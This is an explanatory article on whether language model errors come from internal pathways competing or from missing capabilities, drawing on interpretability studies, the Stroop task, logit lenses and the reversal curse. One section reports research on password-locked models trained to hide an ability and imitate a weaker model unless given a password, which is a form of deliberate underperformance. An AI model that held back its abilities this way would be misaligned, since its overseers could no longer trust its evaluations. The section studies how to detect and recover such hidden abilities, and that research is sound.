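# Model failures as competition between internal mechanisms

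## The idea that errors come from competition inside the model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. When it gives a wrong answer, one part of its computation may have supported the right answer but been outweighed by another part that supported a wrong one. An error therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the knowledge or skill to answer correctly.

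*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The task is to go by the prompt, so the right continuation is "Google". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, favours the prompt's version over the real-world fact in 96% of such cases. In the rest it favours the fact, which for this prompt would be "Apple", a true answer but the wrong one for the task. Because the model copies the stated name almost every time, a simple lack of ability is a less likely explanation for the exceptions.

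A *pathway* is a set of model components that together carry a computation from the input to an effect on the output. *Pathway competition* occurs when two separable pathways support different answers on the same input and the stronger one decides the output. A model has a *missing capability*, by contrast, when none of its pathways computes the right answer on the inputs in question. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the model, as researchers do in mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

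### How a language model arrives at an answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), and every layer adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and that it does no processing of its own.

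Each layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information from earlier token positions to the current one, so a head at the end of the iPhone prompt can fetch information from the position of "Google". One well-known type, the *induction head*, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, a simple form of copying. The *multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer* transforms the vector at each position without looking at the others. In earlier research on factual recall, which Ortu and colleagues build on, MLP layers play a large part in retrieving stored facts such as the maker of the iPhone.

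If x is the residual stream at one position, a the combined output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP layer, then layer number l performs the update

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

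The additions matter a great deal for what follows. Since the final vector is a sum, and since multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up, the logit of "Google" is also a sum, with one contribution from each head and each MLP layer. The same holds for the logit of "Apple". Several components can therefore raise different answers at once, and the output depends on the totals. (A normalisation step rescales the vector just before the last multiplication, so the split into contributions is exact only if that scale is held fixed.)

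Elhage and colleagues took this accounting further in a very small model with one attention layer and no MLP layers. They rewrote the model as a sum in which each term is a path from an input token to the output logits. One path runs directly from the current token to the output and carries statistics about word pairs, such as the tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack". Each attention head adds another path, which brings in an earlier token. These paths can favour different continuations. Larger models are harder to decompose this way, because later components use the outputs of earlier ones and the MLP layers do not separate as cleanly.

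Researchers also describe the contents of the residual stream in terms of *features*, which are directions in the model's activations that represent something recognisable, such as a known name. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats features in the residual stream as combinations of the outputs of all previous components. A pathway may therefore involve more than one head or layer.

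Components also oppose each other when a model is working normally, so finding two that do is not evidence of a fault. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives two examples. In GPT-2 small, certain heads promote the right name while others lower the score of whichever token currently scores highest, which seems to limit the model's confidence. In an image network, a car detector is activated by wheels at the bottom of the picture and windows at the top, and inhibited by wheels at the top and windows at the bottom. Competition explains an error only if the two sides support different answers and the side supporting the right one lost.

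### A toy example with two pathways

Suppose only two pathways affect the iPhone prompt. One reads the prompt and adds 3.0 to the logit of "Google". The other retrieves the stored fact and adds 4.2 to the logit of "Apple". The *logit difference* d, the right answer's logit minus its rival's, is 3.0 − 4.2 = −1.2. "Google" gets 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) of the two answers' combined probability. For d = −1.2 that is about 23%, and the model answers "Apple".

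Now weaken the memory pathway and leave the prompt pathway alone.

| Memory pathway adds to "Apple" | Logit difference | Share of "Google" |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (full strength) | −1.2 | 23% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.1 (half strength) | +0.9 | 71% |
| 0 (removed) | +3.0 | 95% |

Halving the strength of the memory pathway changes the model's answer from "Apple" to the correct "Google", although the model has learned nothing new. A cut of slightly less than 30% produces a tie. If the model instead lacked the capability to answer correctly, so that no pathway added anything to "Google", weakening the memory pathway would shrink the preference for "Apple", but even removing it completely would only make the two answers tie.

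Competition in the toy model consists only of adding the pathways' contributions and converting the totals into probabilities; no component compares the two answers. The logit difference also doesn't show whether the stronger pathway raised one answer or lowered the other. A pathway that subtracted 4.2 from "Google" would produce the same −1.2 as one that added 4.2 to "Apple". Pathways in real models could also work by subtraction, given the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small.

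The strengths of the pathways are known in advance in the toy example, but in a real model researchers have to discover them by interfering with the computation. One way is *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applied ablation to a head that lowers the score of a name the prompt has repeated. In a model with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), replacing this head's output with its average cut the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still chose the right name in 77.7% of cases. In a model with a billion parameters, the same procedure removed about half of the difference and accuracy stayed at 99.3%. One head can apparently supply a large part of the logit difference without determining the answer.

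*Activation patching* means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used it on prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning, such as by defining "small" as "big". Wang copied in activations at three word positions from a matched prompt that used a neutral word. This restored 92% to 106% of the margin that the familiar meaning had taken away.

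### Where the idea came from

Psychologists had a detailed model of competing pathways by 1990, decades before GPT-2. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. They take longer to say "red" when the word GREEN is printed in red ink. When they read the word instead, the ink colour hardly affects their speed.

In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) reproduced this pattern in a small neural network. One pathway processed the colour and another the word, and both fed the same response units. Additional units represented the instruction ("respond to colour" or "respond to word") and made the relevant pathway more responsive. Training presented word examples ten times as often as colour examples, so the word pathway developed stronger connections. As a result, it still sent some activation to the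 response units when the instruction was to respond to colour.

Cohen and colleagues held that a pathway's strength varies by degree and depends on practice. They drew support from an experiment in which Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. At first, the ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but after 20 days of practice, the shape interfered with naming the colour. Colour naming is the weaker process in the standard Stroop task, but in this experiment it started as the stronger one and became the weaker through training alone.

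In the 1990 network, unlike in the iPhone case, the word slows the correct response but is too weak to replace it. Language models do give the wrong response. *CogBattery* (2026) gave a range of them text versions of psychological tests and found that their accuracy on the Stroop task fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people, though the effect was smaller in models with 27 billion parameters or more. Scores like these show interference, but they don't show that it comes from two pathways.

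Interference can also occur when the model answers correctly, in which case a test that counts only right and wrong answers would miss it. In one of Wang's examples, the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", and the competing answer is "hospital", a word usually associated with "doctor". Gemma-2-2B-Instruct still rated "forest" more likely than "hospital", but the log-probability margin was about 8.0, compared with 16.8 when a neutral word replaced "doctor". Wang found this kind of interference, on average, in all 11 open models tested.

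A second source is the study of shortcuts in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow stands on a beach, because it relied on the grass. The paper also describes tests that set cues against each other, such as a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. Such pictures resemble the iPhone prompt in structure, but the cause of the error may differ. Competition requires that the model learned both the shortcut and the better rule, and the cow classifier may never have learned what a cow looks like.

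*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) connects the two lines of work. It starts from shortcut behaviour in language models and uses patching to trace failures to a particular route through the network. It also raises a problem with inferring ability from correct answers. Some models tend to assume that a constraint applies, so their correct answers when it does apply can come from this default, which produces wrong answers when it does not.

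Earlier studies had mostly traced one mechanism at a time, such as copying or factual recall. Ortu and colleagues proposed tracing several together to find out how one comes to dominate the final prediction. It is uncertain how far their findings extend to larger models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B but found much less specialisation among the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which heads labelled as serving memory or context switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. It is therefore safer to identify a pathway by what it does on a stated set of inputs than by a permanent list of parts.

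### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that some language model errors occur because the mechanism that would produce the right answer loses to another, and the strong form is that most do. A few well-established cases would be enough to show the weak form. Testing the strong form requires counting how many of the errors models make in ordinary use arise this way. Experiments on conflict cannot provide that count, because their designers select prompts for which two mechanisms favor different answers.

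Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue for the weak form in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the setting that gave only the candidates' names. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts in isolation. In a second test of 500 everyday choices with a tempting wrong option, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

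Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which each prompt activates several possible lines of inference, weighted by how often they appeared in the training text. A frequent but wrong line can then outweigh a rare but correct one. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which limits it to cases where the model has not learned how they relate. The evidence is also behavioural, so it establishes that the facts were available, but the competing paths are an interpretation. Hu and colleagues appropriately claim only that "some hallucinations" arise in this way.

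*BrainBench* (2026) comes closer to the strong form. It proposes reliance on surface heuristics as a "unifying explanation" for why models fail its brainteasers. A typical item asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Models that recommend walking presumably know that the car has to be there, and the paper attributes the error to a failure to activate that knowledge. Models averaged 40% accuracy on this category of question. But because the obvious answer to a brainteaser is wrong, such errors will be more common on this benchmark than elsewhere.

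Results from longer practical tasks are some evidence against the strong form of this idea. *Blind Spots* (2026) examined AI agents working in a computer terminal and used GPT-5 to classify their failed attempts. Repeated steps, disregard of the task specification and weak checking were among the most frequent failures for every model, and the small models showed all three much more often than the larger GLM-5.2. The paper attributes the gap to general capabilities such as finding a solution and verifying it. If that is correct, the small models made many of their additional errors because they never found a right answer, not because something outweighed it. Some of these errors could still come from competition. A judge that sees only the record of an attempt cannot tell whether an agent that ignored an instruction had no pathway for following it or had one that lost to another pathway.

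## Telling a lost competition from a missing capability

To test for competition, researchers need a definition they can check on a particular input. Suppose the model ranks a wrong answer w above the right answer r on that input. The error is a *lost competition* if one pathway raises r relative to w, a separable pathway raises w relative to r by more, and the model would have ranked r above w if the second pathway had been weaker. Two pathways are separable if researchers can weaken one and leave the other's effect roughly unchanged. The error comes from a *missing capability* if no pathway computes r on inputs of this kind.

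A single error can have trivial causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, random variation in the output and mistakes in extracting the model's answer. It treats one failed item as an observation and looks for weaknesses only across groups of similar items.

A missing capability is also harder to prove than a competition. Researchers can establish a competition by finding both pathways, but their only evidence for a missing capability is a search that finds nothing. A prompt nobody has found might still bring the ability out, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

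### Five tests for competition

A failure counts as a lost competition only if the model computes the right answer on the failing input itself. Correct answers to other prompts aren't enough to show this. The models that Hu and colleagues tested often answered questions about the separate facts correctly, but may not have retrieved those facts during the harder question.

To check whether a model had computed the answer, researchers read its activations partway through the computation. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct. They can also use Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe it in words. Either method can overstate what the model had computed. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) applied Patchscopes to questions that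 need two facts in a row, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When a model had answered wrongly, they could still decode the right final answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. But they copied each activation into every layer of the separate prompt, drew three continuations each time and counted a success if the answer appeared even once. The layers above the copied activation also keep computing, so some of these answers may have formed during the decoding.

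A lost competition also requires a rival, meaning a separate mechanism that promotes the wrong answer. If a model adds 27 and 34 and drops the carry, it answers 51 through one faulty computation, which doesn't require a rival. Researchers can look for a rival by ablating groups of components. Removing a real rival should lower the wrong answer's score and leave the right answer's score roughly unchanged. This test can mislead when a component contributes to both answers or to the task in general, because removing it impairs both answers. A search that picks components by how well they separate two answers can also create the appearance of two competing mechanisms.

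Finding a rival mechanism still doesn't show that it caused the error. Weakening the rival also has to restore the right answer. This test can mislead when only two answers are possible, because anything that disturbs the wrong answer promotes the right one. In a real model with no pathway for the right answer, small leftover influences would break the tie seen in the toy example and favour the right answer about half the time.

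In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) guarded against this problem by asking two yes/no questions about each item, one with "yes" as the right answer and one with "no". They gave credit only if the model got both right, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. They also added random noise to the activations, with ten samples at each of two strengths in every layer they tried. The noise repaired far fewer errors than their targeted changes did. For open-ended questions, a comparable check is whether the right answer beats all the alternatives after the repair, not just the original rival.

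A repair should add no information about the answer. Halving the strength of a pathway adds very little, but copying an activation from a run in which the model answered correctly may add a lot, because the copied vector can contain the answer. *Back-patching* avoids this problem by taking an activation from a later layer and inserting it into an earlier layer while the same prompt runs again, so the inserted activation comes from the model's own processing of the failing input.

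Even so, the choice of layers can leak information about the correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later source layer and an earlier target layer. If researchers try every pair and count the error as repaired when any of them works, they are using the answer key to choose the pair. That choice can supply almost 9 bits of information (log₂ 496), while a yes/no answer needs only one. The repairs may still be genuine, but checking this requires a random baseline with the same number of attempts.

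Researchers can rule out a repair tailored to particular questions by choosing the components and the size of the change on one set of inputs, then applying them unchanged to another. This test can still mislead if the new inputs share a template with the old ones, or if nobody checks whether the repair breaks answers that were right before. Biran and colleagues and Lepori and colleagues both searched separately for the layers where the intervention worked on each question, so neither group meets this standard. Both say their interventions are not yet practical for this reason.

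### Errors that fit neither diagnosis

Models can fail two-hop questions even when they have the necessary facts and there is no obvious rival mechanism. Biran and colleagues kept only failures in which the model answered each half of the question correctly when asked separately, for example naming John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse. They also removed questions that the model could answer with half of the information missing. This left 202 to 595 failures for each of six Llama and Pythia models.

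In these models, early layers identify Lennon and later layers look up the spouse. If Lennon becomes available too late, the remaining layers may not contain the needed fact. In Llama 3 8B, Lennon or the equivalent middle entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at 11.9 when it was wrong. The same delay appeared in four of the six models, but in the other two the entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

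Back-patching gave the model a second pass through the earlier layers, and for 32% to 66% of the failures, at least one combination of layers produced the right answer. If the right answer forms too late, weakening the rival won't help. By the strict definition, a model that never completes the second step lacks the capability on that input. But that label would suggest teaching the model facts it already has, when it needs more computation to combine them. Biran and colleagues expect that having the model write out its intermediate steps would work far better than back-patching.

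*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, gives a general method for finding where such a chain breaks. It measures performance on a step under three conditions: as the model normally performs it, with the correct results of the earlier steps supplied, and with false results supplied. If a model names the right spouse once it has been told "John Lennon", the spouse lookup works and the failure is in an earlier step. The method cannot distinguish a result that came too late from one that lost to a competing result, because supplying the correct result fixes both problems.

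A model can also read information before it is ready. One prompt in the study by Lepori and colleagues mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. As the model moves through its layers, one process uses the fishing rod to settle the meaning of "bank" while another carries information from "bank" to the question. If the second process carries that information over before the first has finished, the question tokens receive an unsettled or wrong meaning. Lepori and colleagues made this more likely by inserting up to five unrelated sentences, which sharply reduced accuracy.

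In Gemma-2-9B, the model's eventual answer became visible at about layer 20, roughly halfway through. Blocking attention to the fishing rod reduced accuracy and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences increased it, but only in the first half of the layers. Back-patching the later, better version of "bank" into earlier layers also repaired many errors. The gains were similar when Lepori and colleagues held the copied activation constant from the target layer up to the source layer, so that it received no extra processing. This supports the view that back-patching helps by changing the order of processing rather than by adding computation.

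One of their datasets shows that timing and competition can be hard to separate. The prompt states that Egypt's capital has changed its name from Cairo to Beirut. A model that still answers "Cairo" may have updated "Egypt" too late, or its memory of Cairo may have outweighed the prompt. Back-patching helped here as well, which favours the timing account, but the patching experiments did not weaken the memory of Cairo, so they do not rule out competition.

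A pathway may also be on time but weak. Suppose it adds 0.3 to the right answer's logit, while thirty unrelated components each add 0.02 to the logit of a common but wrong word. The wrong word leads by 0.3, and the right answer gets 43% of their combined probability. Removing any one of the thirty components changes almost nothing, so there is no rival pathway to find. Tripling the weak pathway's strength would put the right answer ahead by 0.3. This case differs from competition only in degree, since a researcher could group the thirty components and call them a pathway. That grouping is justified only if the components do something together besides favouring the wrong word, such as retrieving a particular memory.

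Repeated sampling can help identify weak pathways, because the right answer should appear some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them into practically impossible, unstable and reliably solvable. A weak pathway would usually put a task in the unstable group. But an occasional success proves little by itself. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that outputs random tokens and would eventually produce every right answer. The success rate therefore has to be higher than guessing would achieve.

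### A fact that works in only one direction

In the clearest case of a missing capability, the model has learned the relevant fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When they asked who composed the work, the largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first instead, its accuracy on the same kind of question was 0%.

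Accuracy alone can't rule out competition, since the right name might have received a boost that was too small to win. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same training set, and found no detectable difference. A pathway that supported the right name should have made it more probable than a random one. An opposing pathway could hide this effect by cancelling it exactly, but that would have to happen across 30 facts, several model sizes and repeated training runs.

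The models can reverse a sentence in the prompt, so they have the logic but lack a link from the description to the name in their stored knowledge. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) supplied this link by training models on text in both directions, keeping units such as names intact in the reversed text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that the training objective also matters. On one reversal task, GLM, which is trained with a different objective from Llama's, reached about 80% accuracy while Llama scored 0%.

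Evidence from real facts is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded in 33%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in its training data, so the failures could include links it never learned, links it learned weakly and links that lost to a competing mechanism. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions because it was trained to protect personal information.

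### What it means to have a capability

Whether a model that fails at a task "can" do it depends on what "can" means. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. An expert who misses a forged vase in a dark room has not lost the ability to recognise forgeries. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines and asks which of their strange errors reflect a real difference in capacity and which are superficial. A lost competition is a failure of performance.

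*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. "Latent" covers more than lost competitions, since it would also apply to a result that comes too late or a pathway that the input never activates.

Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account, based on the philosophical idea that someone can do a thing if they would succeed when they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds on the inputs where its output is best explained as directed at the task. The conditions include the prompt's wording and the method of choosing tokens. They use "trying" as shorthand for this directedness and do not claim that models have intentions.

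One behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task checks that its output changes when a relevant detail changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. For "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of" 23 and 34. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" gives the right answer but fails the test, because it would still output 57 if the numbers changed.

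The same test applies to the iPhone prompt. If GPT-2 small answers "Apple" when the prompt names Google, and would also answer "Apple" if it named Samsung, then its output doesn't depend on the prompt's claim. The answer therefore doesn't count as an attempt to follow the prompt, and the error isn't evidence that the model lacks that ability. This supports the idea that a model can keep an ability even when the mechanism behind it loses a competition.

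It also risks explaining away any failure by saying that the model didn't try. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence for a capability is weak if the model tries on only a narrow range of inputs. They also discuss a well-known objection to the philosophical account, which is that a nervous person might dance well if they tried, yet be unable to try. A model in which the rival pathway always wins would be in a similar position. One solution they consider is to require that some available action leads to success, where an action is more available the more likely the model is to produce it.

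Harding and Sharadin allow researchers to change the prompt when looking for a capability, but competition is defined in terms of the input on which the model failed. A model can therefore have a capability in their sense even if it had no active pathway for the right answer on that input, so good performance with a better prompt doesn't settle whether the original failure was a lost competition.

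### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that models hold but don't express. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

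K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs).

The scores came either from the model's output probabilities or from a probe that read its activations. The probe ranked answers better in every comparison, with an average relative advantage of 40% over the best output-based score. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

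In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero, while the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. This may be a competition between two associations with "B58", but they did not trace either association through the model.

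A more basic problem with using these results as evidence of competition is that the probe reads the activations after the model has processed the question together with a candidate answer. It therefore shows that the model can help to recognise the right answer when someone supplies it, but not that the model retrieves the answer from the question alone. In the 1,000-sample cases, the retrieval pathway may have lost the competition, been very weak or not existed.

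A probe can also learn to do the task itself. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues used a simple linear classifier, trained it on separate questions and made sure it could not learn the test facts. They trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to detect the model's own signs of correctness. It could still pick up general clues to plausibility, such as the word "Volvo" appearing in both the question and the answer. Because one probe works across many questions, its ranking is unlikely to be purely accidental, but showing that the model itself uses the same information would require intervening on the activations.

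### When a repair teaches the ability

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, makes the same problem worse. If the model then succeeds, the examples may have revealed an ability it already had or taught it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this with *password-locked models*, which they knew had the ability because they had hidden it themselves. They trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model when the prompt lacked the password.

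Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the ability without the password. For tasks that require long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. A model cannot learn to program from one solved problem, so recovery after so little training is evidence that the ability was already there. Harding and Sharadin similarly treat success after a small amount of fine-tuning as indirect evidence of an existing capability. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovery took a few hundred examples. With that many examples, it would be harder to tell in an ordinary model whether training had recovered the ability or taught it. Training a model known to lack the ability on the same examples would show how much a model can learn from them.

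A failed attempt to recover a capability can make it seem missing when it is present. Greenblatt and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without showing it any. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked much less well in mathematics. The locked model still had the mathematical ability, but it imitated Pythia so closely that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

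Natural failures may be harder to undo than these artificial ones. A password-locked model's good behaviour is unusually easy to bring out because the model has recently practised it. In a toy task, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. The experiments also do not show what happens inside a locked model when the password is missing. The strong pathway may run and lose to the imitation of the weak model, or it may not run at all. Only the first case is a lost competition, but either the password or a few demonstrations would restore the good behaviour in both.

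The table applies the five tests to the examples. The toy model is the two-pathway version of the iPhone prompt.

| Example | Right answer computed on the failing input? | Separable rival? | Does weakening the rival help? | Repair free of added information? | Holds on new inputs? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy iPhone model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One prompt only | Lost competition |
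| Two-hop questions (Biran and colleagues) | Middle step often, final answer sometimes | None identified | Not tested | Partly: same prompt, but layers chosen with the answer key | Layers chosen per question | Step finishes too late, in many cases |
| "Bank" after a fishing rod (Lepori and colleagues) | Right meaning forms, often late | None identified | Not tested | Partly, for the same reason | Layers chosen per question | Information read too early |
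| Thirty small influences | Yes, weakly | No single one | No | Yes, if only the weak pathway's strength changes | Invented example | Weak pathway |
| Reversed facts (Berglund and colleagues) | No sign of it | None needed | Not applicable | No: reverse training supplies the link | Failure recurs across models and prompts | Missing capability |
| Volvo B58 (Gekhman and colleagues) | Unknown: the probe sees a supplied answer | BMW association likely, not traced | Not tested | No: someone has to supply the answer | Probe works on new questions | Undecided |
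| Password-locked models (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Unknown without the password | Weak imitation, not traced | Not tested | Password yes, demonstrations no | Yes, often across subjects | Ability present, but outweighed or inactive |

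## Following two rival answers through the layers

To identify failures in which the right answer lost to a rival, researchers need to know which components support each answer. The logit difference helps because, like each logit, it splits into one contribution per component. It also equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it isn't affected by other words' logits or by any amount that a component adds equally to every logit.

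### Splitting the difference into contributions

Adding up the updates of all L layers gives the final vector at a position:

x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

The model normalises this vector before computing the logits. In many recent models, this means dividing the vector by σ, a measure of its overall size, and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. To get a token's logit, the model takes the dot product (written "·") of that token's output vector and the normalised vector, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

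Let v be the right answer's output vector minus the rival's, with each entry multiplied by its learned constant. Then the logit difference is

d = v · x(L) / σ = [v · x(0) + v · a(1) + v · m(1) + … + v · m(L)] / σ.

Each a(l) is a sum over attention heads, so a head with output h contributes v · h / σ. This method is called *direct logit attribution*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold σ fixed at the value it had in the run. The result describes that run correctly, but it doesn't predict what would happen without a given component, because removing the component would also change σ. Since σ is positive and divides every contribution equally, it can widen or narrow the gap between two answers but cannot change which one leads. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average entry, which doesn't disturb the sum, and adds a learned vector, which gives d a fixed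 extra term.)

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Adding up the contributions layer by layer gives a running difference. The *logit lens*, a method from 2020, produces a similar curve by applying the final normalisation to each intermediate vector x(l) and computing the logits as if it were the final vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to setting the output of all the remaining layers to zero. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the right continuation, C, might enter the lens's top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end.

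The logit lens divides each vector by its own size, σ. If σ at layer 2 is half its final value, a running difference of 1.5 appears as 3.0. The two curves have different heights, but they cross zero at the same layer unless the normalisation adds a constant.

A more serious problem is that the middle layers may not represent a word in the form the output step requires. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens was also biased towards some words regardless of the text. This bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. An early lead for "Google" could therefore come from the lens. Researchers can check this by measuring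 the same difference on unrelated prompts.

The *tuned lens* corrects for this by translating each vector before decoding it. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l), and applied the logit lens to A(l)x(l) + b(l). They trained both to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target was the model's output and not the correct answer, training put little pressure on the lens to learn facts the model lacked. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the final output better. Belrose and colleagues also removed individual directions from the activations of Pythia 410M. The directions whose removal most changed the lens's output also tended to be those whose removal most changed the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18).

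A finding such as "the right answer appears at layer 9" depends partly on the choice of lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 5–8% with the logit lens and 30–36% with a learned lens, which also made the computation under study visible six layers earlier.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites an argument that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate concepts and show the final answer, because its training rewards anything that predicts the output. On a prompt the model gets wrong, the lens could therefore show the wrong answer leading before the model has done the computation that puts it ahead.

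The newer *Jacobian lens* replaces the trained translation with one derived from the model itself. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines its matrix as the average effect, over many texts, of small changes at one layer on the vector at a later layer. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix leaves the vector unchanged. But a derivative describes small changes around one input, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines what the derivative still captures after averaging over prompts and positions. The average may be a poor guide to an unusual prompt, such as one that contradicts a well-known fact.

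### Two runs that end at the same difference

Suppose a five-layer model gives a wrong answer on two prompts, with a final logit difference of −0.9 each time. For simplicity, the starting vector contributes nothing.

| Layer | First run: contribution | First run: running difference | Second run: contribution | Second run: running difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
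| 2 | +1.1 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 2.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

In both runs, the right answer ends with 29% of the two answers' combined probability. In the first run, it would have had 89% after layer 3, but the wrong answer then overtook it. We would expect this reversal if an early pathway supported the right answer and a later one outweighed it. Real models can behave similarly. When a prompt contained examples with wrong answers, Belrose and colleagues often found higher accuracy at an intermediate layer than at the last.

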